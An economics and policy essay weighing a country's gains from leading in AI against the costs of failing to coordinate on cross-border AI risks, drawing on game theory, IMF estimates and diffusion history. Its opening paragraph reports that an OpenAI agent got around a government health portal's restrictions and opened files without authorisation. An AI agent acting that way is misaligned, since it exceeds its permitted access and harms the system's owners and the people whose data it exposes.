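# National gains from leading in AI and the cost of failing to manage its cross-border risks together

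## What is being compared

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) justify the effort by what success will bring their own people: faster growth, better public services, protection from rivals. The same systems can harm people in other countries who had no part in building them. American companies have built the world's most capable AI models since 2023, by the reckoning of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In June 2026 an agent of one of those companies, OpenAI, got around the restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened files without authorisation, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by searching websites and running code.)

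The comparison is between what a country's population gains, if anything, from leading in AI and what the same population loses when states leave shared risks unmanaged. The gain is a question for the economics of innovation, and the loss is one for the theory of public goods and of cooperation between states. The two are awkward to compare because much of the gain would arrive as ordinary income, year by year, while much of the possible loss would come from events that may never happen.

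### Terms

A *national AI lead* is a country's advantage over others in building the most capable AI systems, as distinct from using AI widely. *AI's Economic Winners*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats the two as fairly independent and cites a Microsoft estimate that ranks the United States only twenty-fourth by the share of people who use generative AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, splits the American contest with China into five races. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security work, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety that both sides should want to avoid. Only the first race concerns a national AI lead as defined here. Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in that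 race, and they call its position in the other four far more precarious.

The *gain from leading* is how much better off a country's people are because their country leads in AI than they would be using AI developed elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises average income by 10 percent in a country that leads, and would have raised it by 8 percent had the country bought its AI from abroad. The gain from leading is then 2 percentage points, not the full 10. Its size also depends on who would lead instead. The gain is small if the alternative is a friendly supplier that sells to everyone, but much larger if that supplier is hostile and withholds its best systems or uses them as a weapon.

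*Cross-border AI risk* is the chance that AI built or used in one country harms people in others. Kahl and Mitre list misuse by rogue states or non-state groups, unintended military escalation, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them.

Harm of this kind is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose that testing a new AI system thoroughly costs a country 10 units, in money and delay, and averts expected harm worth 6 units at home and 9 abroad. The test is worth doing for the world as a whole, because it averts 15 units of expected harm at a cost of 10. A government that counts only its own people will skip the test, because they would bear the full cost of 10 and avoid only 6 units of harm.

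Lower cross-border risk is close to a *global public good*, which is something that benefits every country, that no country can be excluded from, and that one country can use without leaving less for others. If testing in one country prevents a worldwide epidemic, every other country is safer whether or not it helped pay for the testing. Countries are therefore tempted to *free ride*, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

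### Two games

Two such countries, A and B, each choose whether to test or to skip the test and race on. If both test, each gives up 10, saves 6 through its own test and 9 through the other's, and ends up 5 ahead. If only A tests, A ends up 4 behind and B, which gives up nothing, ends up 9 ahead. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −4, 9 |
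| **A races** | 9, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If B tests, A gets 9 by racing and 5 by testing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −4 by testing. Racing is better by 4 either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and each gets 0 instead of the 5 each would get if both tested. Trust does not help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would test.

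In a different case, the disaster can start in either country and spreads to both, so one careless country is enough to cause it. Testing then averts nothing unless both countries do it, in which case each avoids harm worth 15 at a cost of 10.

| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −10, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

The second table is a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if the other does. (Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry.) If A thinks B will test with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 5*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 10 from testing and 0 from racing. So A should test if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test. If it thinks B is less likely than that to test, A should race, even though both countries want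 the same outcome.

*Coordination failure* has a broad and a strict sense. In the broad sense, states end up worse off than they could have been by acting together, as in the bottom right corner of both tables. In the strict sense, they are stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, where an outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Only the stag hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual testing and mutual racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual racing is stable. Reassurance can therefore be enough to get two countries out of mutual racing in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of many more rounds. People who disagree about an AI race often disagree, without saying so, about which table describes it.

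### The American lead in late 2026

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, adjusting for how hard each one is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

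In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. How much this narrowed America's lead depends on the measure. Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated how long before Kimi K3 an American model had reached the same score. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis gives more than half of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability.

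Both of those figures describe past progress. Another measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is usually less certain because it is a forecast. For example, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, roughly nine to eleven months after the announcement. A government that wants to know how much time its lead gives it needs this forecast more than the backward-looking figure.

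Estimates from the autumn still differ. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek survey, reports that China is closing in quickly and leads on several indicators. Part of the evidence is a trial in which seven models built the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but the job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The trial is good evidence about price on a routine task but weak evidence about capability at the frontier. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, but a percentage does not show how long the follower would need to catch up.

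Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the latest Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change in the index's method accounts for a little of the 18-point gap. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that puts two slightly older models six to seven months apart, and suggests that tighter American chip controls could widen the gap to nine months.

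The usual figure may also be too low. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured lead. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American work closely, for example by training their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). About seven months is therefore a fair single estimate for late 2026, though the true lead is more likely to be longer than shorter.

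A second lag, which affects everyone, including China, is between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also reports that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, which would make 8 points nearly seven months of progress. Scores jump when new models are released, so an estimate in months can vary considerably with the method. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

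Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, though still behind the American frontier. So a country without a leading developer of its own, or a criminal group, can have roughly what the leader has now within a year, and often sooner.

Former American official Chris McGuire argues in a VOA report that the gap is short enough for China to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation, including the dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to in September.

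### The argument to be tested

The case for putting coordination ahead of the lead has five premises:

1. The leading country keeps only part of the gain from the AI it develops.
2. Only part of what the country keeps reaches its people.
3. The gravest harms that AI could do cross borders.
4. For the leading country's own people, the expected loss from failed coordination exceeds the gain from leading.
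5. States can reduce that loss by agreement.

If all five hold, even a government that cares only about its own population should put coordination ahead of leading in AI wherever the two conflict.

The first two premises reduce the gain from leading but don't show that it is small, since a modest share of an enormous total can still be a great deal. The third implies that the leading country has a stake in what happens elsewhere, but it could be true even if the gravest harms were very unlikely. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which uses "failed coordination" in the broad sense and counts as a loss only the part of the risk that acting together would remove. If cooperation would cut the chance of a disaster from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100, the expected loss from failing to cooperate is one hundredth of the disaster's harm, because the remaining 2 in 100 chance exists either way.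 The practical conclusion also requires the fifth premise, because if no agreement can lower the risk, a country gains nothing by giving up the lead in the hope of one.

The comparison applies only where leading in AI conflicts with managing its cross-border risks together. ChinaTalk's article argues that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than people expect, because Chinese companies would have less American progress to learn from. If that is right, governments have to choose between the two in fewer cases.

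The main counterargument is that a lead protects a country against its rival. On this view, the alternative to American leadership is Chinese leadership, which would cost a country's people far more than some income. A lead also helps safety, because a country that is well ahead can stop to test its systems without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this case in an essay that Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes and disputes. Amodei wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down. He warns that if they slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Anyone who accepts this argument will count security as a large part of the gain from leading, and will doubt the fourth premise even if they grant the first three.

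Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead in AI would be enough. None had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better".

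## How much of the gain from AI the leading country keeps

The case for putting coordination first assumes that a leading country keeps only part of the gain from the AI it develops. Whether that is true depends on who benefits from an invention. The company behind it gets some of the benefit, as profits above the ordinary return on its investment. Customers get *consumer surplus*, the value of a product to them beyond the price they pay. A law firm that would have paid up to $1,000 a month for an AI model but pays $200 has a surplus of $800 a month. Rival companies gain knowledge without paying for it when they take the product apart, hire the inventor's staff or read what its researchers publish.

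When knowledge leaks to rivals, they usually bring out competing products, so prices fall and most of the value soon passes to customers. *Capture* is the part of the total benefit that the inventor, or the inventor's country, keeps.

### What inventors keep

The best-known estimate of capture comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he asked how much of the value of new technology went to the companies that introduced it. (The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the prospect of a temporary monopoly is what draws companies to innovate.)

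Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. The innovator keeps as profit whatever part of the saving it doesn't pass on to customers through lower prices. He assumed that innovators start by keeping a certain fraction of the saving and that competition then reduces that fraction. If so, profits should be higher when productivity grows faster, and the size of that effect can be used to estimate the fraction. Using data for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators start with about 7 percent of the saving and that their profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year. Over the life of an innovation, that leaves them with about 2.2 percent of its total value.

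A simplified version of the calculation shows how an initial share of 7 percent becomes about 2 percent over time. Let *a* be the share of the cost saving that the innovator keeps at first, *d* the yearly rate at which that share decays, and *r* the yearly rate at which people discount future benefits. If the cost saving is permanent, the innovator's share of its present value is *a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*). With *r* at 10 percent and *d* at 20 percent, that is 7 × 0.10/0.30, or 2.3 percent. If *d* were only 5 percent, the share would be 4.7 percent.

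The decay rate could be much higher for AI. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so the extra profit on any one model may not last long. A decay rate of 100 percent a year would cut the innovator's share to 0.6 percent. Releasing new models regularly does not raise the share, because each new model adds to the total value as well as to profits. The share would be larger if the starting fraction were above 7 percent, which may be too low for a product with few close substitutes.

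Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and again found that the share innovators kept as profit was tiny. Both results are averages over all productivity growth, including improvements that no company could have owned, and the maker of a single product, such as a patented drug, can keep a far larger share. His measure of profit also leaves out inventors' high pay, most of which stays in the country where they live.

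More importantly, the 2 percent is the share that companies keep, and their country can keep much more. Most customers of American businesses are American, so much of the 98 percent of an innovation's value that goes to customers stays in the United States.

### A national account

A country gains from AI through the profits its residents own and the surplus its users enjoy. Let *P* be worldwide profits and *S* worldwide users' surplus, including whatever reaches users through imitation. If residents of the leading country own a fraction *d* of the profits and a fraction *h* of the surplus arises at home, the country gets *dP* + *hS*. It would still get *hS* if it used AI just as much but left others to build it, so its gain from leading is *dP*.

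Suppose the world gains 100 from AI, of which 10 is profit and 90 is users' surplus. Suppose also that residents of the leading country own 80 percent of the profits and that the country receives 25 percent of the users' surplus, roughly America's share of world output. The leading country then gets 8 in profits and 22.5 in surplus, for a total of 30.5. If it were a follower but used AI just as much, it would still get the 22.5 in surplus, so leading adds 8, and the country would get about three-quarters of its gain from AI without leading.

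Even 8 is a slight overestimate of the gain from leading if investors can buy foreign shares. A follower whose residents were entitled to a tenth of the leader's profits would receive 1, which would reduce the gain from leading to 7.

The answer moves a great deal with the share that goes to profits:

| Case | If the country leads | If another country leads | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
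| Profits are 2 of 100 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 1.6 |
| Profits are 10 of 100 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 8 |
| Profits are 50 of 100 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 40 |
| The leader, whoever it is, excludes foreigners | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |

If profits make up half of the total, the gain from leading is five times as large, partly because users everywhere pay more for the same AI, which lowers a follower's total from 22.5 to 12.5.

The last row assumes that profits are proportional to use, so a leader that sells only at home earns 2.5 in profits instead of 10, of which its residents own 2. With the 22.5 in home users' surplus, that makes 24.5. The leading country is therefore 6 worse off than if it had sold to everyone. Exclusion raises the gain from leading only because a country that failed to lead would get nothing. If the other country would have gone on selling, then leading and excluding foreigners brings a gain of just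 2. (Cutting off a rival may also bring security, which this account leaves out.)

Two things matter most: the share of AI's value that goes to profits, and what another country would do if it led in AI. Evidence can partly settle the first.

### Profits, prices and suppliers

Revenue doesn't measure what a country gains from leading in AI, though people often quote the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia for that purpose. AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips, electricity and staff, so it isn't all profit. Revenue also doesn't show what users gain, since a very cheap product can be worth a great deal to its customers and bring in very little. Investment doesn't measure the national gain either. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese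 figure. Building data centres raises measured output during construction, but for the country as a whole it is a cost of getting the gain from AI.

Prices are better evidence, and they have fallen quickly. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), reports that the price of running certain frontier models has dropped by more than 99 percent. If something that cost $100 now costs $1, a customer who would have paid the old price saves $99, while the seller cannot make more than $1 on the sale. Nearly all of the saving has gone to users. But this applies to AI of a given capability. The newest models still cost more, and some buyers will always want the newest.

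The price of the alternatives limits that premium. Kimi K3 built the coffee-shop website for about a quarter of Fable 5's price, and an American company can't charge much more than a Chinese one for routine work of that kind.

Competition between American AI companies can also reduce how much foreigners pay. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines American AI systems directing workers in German factories. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain. If several competed for the business, the German firms that supply the factories and workers might take most of it instead. A government that wanted to maximise its country's share of the gain would therefore have a reason to prefer a monopoly at home, although domestic users would also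 pay the higher prices.

There is also evidence that profits could take a larger share in future. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants at an IMF workshop in December 2025 expected AI to have "winner-take-most" dynamics. Training a frontier model requires huge spending on hardware and data, which keeps out new entrants and concentrates market power in a few firms. Heavy regulation can have the same effect, because large firms can more easily absorb the cost of compliance.

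Market shares so far support both views. CFR cites a study by RAND, another American research organisation, which used website traffic from 135 countries and found that American models received 93 percent of visits to the major American and Chinese platforms in August 2025. But after DeepSeek released a strong model that January, China's share jumped by 10 percentage points to 13 percent within two months, then settled at around 6 percent. It is hard to charge high prices when customers can switch that quickly. Visits are also a poor guide to profits, because many users pay nothing and the counts miss companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

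Much of the profit from AI goes to suppliers, no matter who builds the best models. According to CFR, Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Japan produces roughly 90 percent of two of the essential materials, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. None of these countries leads in AI, but each earns more when the AI race speeds up.

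The same reasoning applies to Nvidia, although it is American. If a British company built the world's best models, it would probably train them on Nvidia chips, and Americans would still earn the profits from those chips. Nvidia's profits depend on America's position in chips and only partly on its position in models. Counting all of them as a gain from leading in AI therefore overstates that gain, unless the country that would otherwise lead is China and it trains its models on Chinese chips.

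Foreigners also own part of the American companies. Foreign pension funds and sovereign wealth funds hold American shares, and the dividends and price gains on those shares go abroad. In the example, if foreigners received two-fifths of the profits instead of one-fifth, the gain from leading would fall from 8 to 6.

Taxes can raise or lower the figure. If the leading country taxes all 10 units of profit at 20 percent, it collects 0.4 from foreign shareholders, and its total from profits rises from 8 to 8.4. But technology companies can place software and patents in foreign subsidiaries and report profits there. If half of the profits are reported in other countries that tax them at the same rate, those countries collect 0.8 from the leading country's shareholders, while the leading country collects only 0.2 from foreign shareholders, and its total falls to 7.4. Participants in the IMF workshop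 expected that if AI spread very quickly, firms would become more mobile and capital would flow to countries with attractions such as favourable tax regimes.

Rapid imitation and falling prices suggest that the profit share for the AI most people use now is much closer to 10 percent than to 50. That share could rise if the number of competitors shrinks.

### The IMF's estimates by country

*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a paper by IMF economists, gives the most detailed estimate of how AI's gains divide between countries. Its model of the world economy uses three factors. *Exposure* is the share of jobs whose tasks AI could affect. *Preparedness* is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Access* is whether a country can get the chips, data and software it needs.

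The three factors determine how much AI raises *total factor productivity*, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For each region, Cerutti and colleagues multiplied preparedness by exposure, divided the result by the same product for a benchmark country, and multiplied the benchmark's productivity boost by this ratio. They then multiplied by access, which is 1 for full access and 0.5 where restrictions apply. For example, preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.64 in China. Exposure in services and other sectors that sell mainly at home is 0.67 in the United States and 0.43 in China. China's boost in those sectors is therefore (0.64 × 0.43)/(0.77 × 0.67), or 53 percent, of the American boost.

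Because economists disagree so much about AI's effect on productivity, the paper has a high case and a low case. In the main scenario, every region has full access. These are the increases in output after ten years, in percent:

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
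| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American figures, 5.6 and 1.9.)

A second scenario halves access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Their gains fall by around one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. A third scenario raises preparedness in poorer countries to the level of the best-prepared country in their group, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

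The model measures the advantage of being rich and well prepared for AI. It has no term for leading in AI, and access is equal everywhere in the main scenario, so the differences between countries, including America's place at the top, come from exposure and preparedness alone. Singapore and Denmark build no leading AI models, yet both score higher than the United States on preparedness. China, which Cerutti and colleagues call an innovation hub, gains less than Europe because more of its people work in manufacturing and other jobs that are less exposed to AI. The model also leaves out foreign ownership, so it can't show profits flowing from users in one country to shareholders in another.

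The gap between the United States and other advanced economies is 0.7 percentage points in the high case and 0.2 in the low case, though neither figure estimates the gain from leading. Both gaps are much smaller than the 3.6-point difference between the two cases for the United States, so in this model, how useful AI turns out to be matters far more than which rich country one lives in.

In the restricted-access scenario, growth in the advanced economies and China barely changes when poorer countries lose access to AI, so the richer economies gain almost nothing from the restriction. Cerutti and colleagues describe better access for poorer countries as a potential "win-win", because faster growth there helps the richer countries too. But under the formula, if a foreign leader halved a rich country's access, that country's productivity boost would also halve. Avoiding that possibility is a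 much better economic reason to want a national AI lead than the American figure at the top of the table.

Another result suggests that the gain depends mainly on using AI at home. Sectors that sell mostly at home, including education and health care, make up 68 percent of American output. Exports from the sectors most exposed to AI, such as software, finance and pharmaceuticals, equal only 1.9 percent of output. In the model, AI makes services sold at home cheaper, so the dollar loses some value against other currencies. American exports then become cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive for Americans, so a little of the gain goes to other countries.

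The estimates leave out unemployment, and Barhoumi and colleagues point out that they don't explicitly include the organisational obstacles that slow companies down. Their productivity assumptions come from studies of generative AI published by early 2025. In the high case, AI adds 4.3 percent to American productivity over ten years, a rate similar to information technology's contribution between 1995 and 2006. If AI becomes able to do most research and most jobs, estimating the gains will require a different kind of model.

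### Whether a lead could compound

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. If it is, the world could see a second divergence like the one historians call the Great Divergence, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper sets out how the American government means to stay in the lead. The historical comparison suggests that using a technology matters at least as much as being first with it, since the divide was between countries that industrialised and those that did not. Germany and the United States started after Britain, and both had overtaken it in industrial output by the First World War.

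Economists have given reasons to think AI could differ from earlier technologies. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that it could reverse the gains poorer countries have made from joining the world economy. AI tends to save labour, and cheap labour is much of what those countries have to sell. It also tends to produce winner-takes-all markets, because software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy. The owner of the best product can therefore supply the whole world and collect the profits.

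Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to favour developed countries in general. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, expect it to favour countries "at the forefront of technological progress", which is closer to a claim about leading. If they are right, the table's row with profits of 50 is a better guide than the row with 10. But the mechanism works only if rivals cannot copy the winner within months, and the evidence so far suggests that they can.

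AI could also speed up AI research. Better models would then help a company build still better ones, so a small lead would grow. Nordhaus's estimate would be a poor guide in that case, since it comes from a period when competitors caught up and profits decayed. Barhoumi and colleagues accept that automated research could accelerate itself but don't think explosive progress is inevitable. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and researchers still have to test what AI proposes. Progress could level off or accelerate without an obvious limit, depending on how strong the feedback is.

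Forethought's essay, which its author calls speculative, considers what accelerating growth would mean for countries if artificial general intelligence (AGI) automated physical as well as mental work. Output could then pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so growth itself would speed up. In the essay's simplest model, each country's output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the pace, so a larger economy grows faster. If two countries start at 2 and 1, with *k* at 0.01, they reach 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, a ratio of three to one. After 45 years they reach 20 and 1.8, a ratio of eleven to one. Under ordinary growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at two to one.

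(The formula gives infinite output after 50 years for the larger country, so it can only describe the stretch before physical limits take hold. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.)

One objection the essay considers is that countries trade, so the blocs they form matter more than each economy alone. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with each other. For the argument to hold, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 percent. But the analogy with Britain is weak evidence for such a large increase. Without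 that increase, the argument applies only to a bloc that already has more than half of world output, such as the United States and its allies.

No country can produce everything it needs, either. Without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering before it could make advanced chips. Forethought replies that a country could decouple gradually or accept a temporary loss for later dominance, and that a loss lasting weeks or months would seem small if output were doubling every year.

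In Forethought's essay, the greatest difficulty for a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world is diffusion, the spread of its technology to other countries. Foreign companies can train their models on the leader's outputs, spies can steal designs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the best way to profit from American AI would be to use it abroad. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

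A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks diffusion would be easier to stop once AI systems do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and so nobody could leak them or sell them to a spy. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be. This argument covers leaks from the laboratory, but a country that sells its AI still gives rivals outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months without such copying, which gives a rough idea of how much secrecy might help at present. The lead would be longer, but still shorter than the years the commenter is sure would be enough.

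The value of a lead of several months depends on how fast the economy grows. If the follower's economy grows along the same path as the leader's but seven months later, the leader is less than 2 percent ahead when output grows by 3 percent a year. The leader is 50 percent ahead if output doubles every year, and its economy is 128 times as large if output doubles every month. Forethought estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be very valuable but far from enough for dominance. Forethought has since added that AI might first improve its own software very rapidly, in which case physical capital could double faster.

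A temporary lead might also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that was ahead when large-scale industry in space became possible could claim much of the rest. Forethought is unsure whether the first country to arrive could take everything, or whether countries would end up with shares close to their shares of world output. In the second case, expanding into space would only preserve an advantage that a country already had.

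An attempt to stop diffusion would also need an actor powerful enough to make it. Forethought considers a small group that seizes control of the government and uses obedient AI systems to run the economy. The country could then dominate the world while most of its people had no claim on the proceeds. Forethought thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies, since they already restrict exports of AI chips to China. For the bloc to work, its members would have to trade freely with each other. Allies with no leading AI company would then share in the growth, and the part of the gain that America had only because it led would again be smaller than the total.

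## Why building AI first is different from using it widely

If a follower country uses AI as much as the leader, it misses little except the leader's extra profits. But it might use AI less, because it gets the technology late or on worse terms, or it might use AI more. Earlier technologies give some evidence about which is more likely.

### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the evidence supported a very different account from the standard one. He sets out that account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

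The standard account is the *leading-sector theory*, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised, according to an IMF book review (2024). In this theory, one country develops a new technology first and dominates the fast-growing industry around it. Because rivals can't yet make the product, the country's companies earn monopoly profits from exports and invest them in staying ahead. The early years decide the outcome, and a few new industries produce most of the growth.

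Ding looks instead at *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies have a large effect only when they spread to the people who could use them. That can take decades, because users have to change how they work. Factories that swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

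Ordinary engineers do most of that work, so Ding thinks a country's success depends on its *skill infrastructure*, the schools, training and professional standards that produce many competent engineers. Brilliant inventors matter less, since other countries can adopt their inventions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading country takes 20 years to spread a technology through its whole economy at a steady pace. A follower starts seven months later but needs only 15 years because it has more engineers. The follower overtakes the leader two years and four months after the leader started. Ten years after the leader started, the follower uses the technology in 63 percent of its economy, and the leader uses it in 50 percent.

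### Three industrial revolutions

Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands between about 1780 and 1840. According to the leading-sector theory, the cause was cotton textiles, which British mills exported worldwide. Ding argues that Britain's advantage came more slowly, as iron machinery spread through many industries. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more of the mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. This case can't show which explanation is right, because Britain was ahead in both invention and use.

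The second case is a better test of the theories. The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy between about 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But in Ding's account, Americans were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The methods spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, helped by a large supply of trained mechanical engineers.

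In the third case, Japan did not overtake the United States, although many Americans in the 1980s feared it would because of its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, gives Ding's explanation. American employers brought computers into far more kinds of work than Japanese employers did, and they had many more software engineers and computer scientists to hire. A defender of the leading-sector theory could answer that the United States also led in software and microprocessors, so Japan had dominated the wrong industries. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s would have slowed its growth under either theory.

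Ding's argument rests on only three cases, and the winner wasn't far behind the frontier in any of them. They are good evidence that a country doesn't need to be first, but they don't show much about a country that is many years behind. America's lead over China in AI is about seven months, well within the range where the argument has historical support.

Ding judges in his book that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI needs, because its computer scientists and AI specialists work throughout the economy. He admits that forecasting technology is speculative. If AI turns out not to be a general-purpose technology, the historical cases will be a poor guide to it.

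### How many people use AI

The United States builds the best AI models, yet people in many other countries are more likely to use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it 21st, up from 24th in late 2025. The measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, in percent:

| Economy | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
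|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| World | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

(The second-quarter figures come from press coverage of Microsoft's September edition. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the American one, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* and TechCentral.ie's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* give most of the others. The United States stayed 21st.)

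Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the success of the highest-ranked countries to early investment in digital infrastructure, training in AI skills and government use of AI. Within the United States, AI use averages 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and is much lower in rural ones, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Ding describes the real contest as getting new technology from the top firms and universities to small businesses in places like Iowa, his home state. The United States is still far from achieving this.

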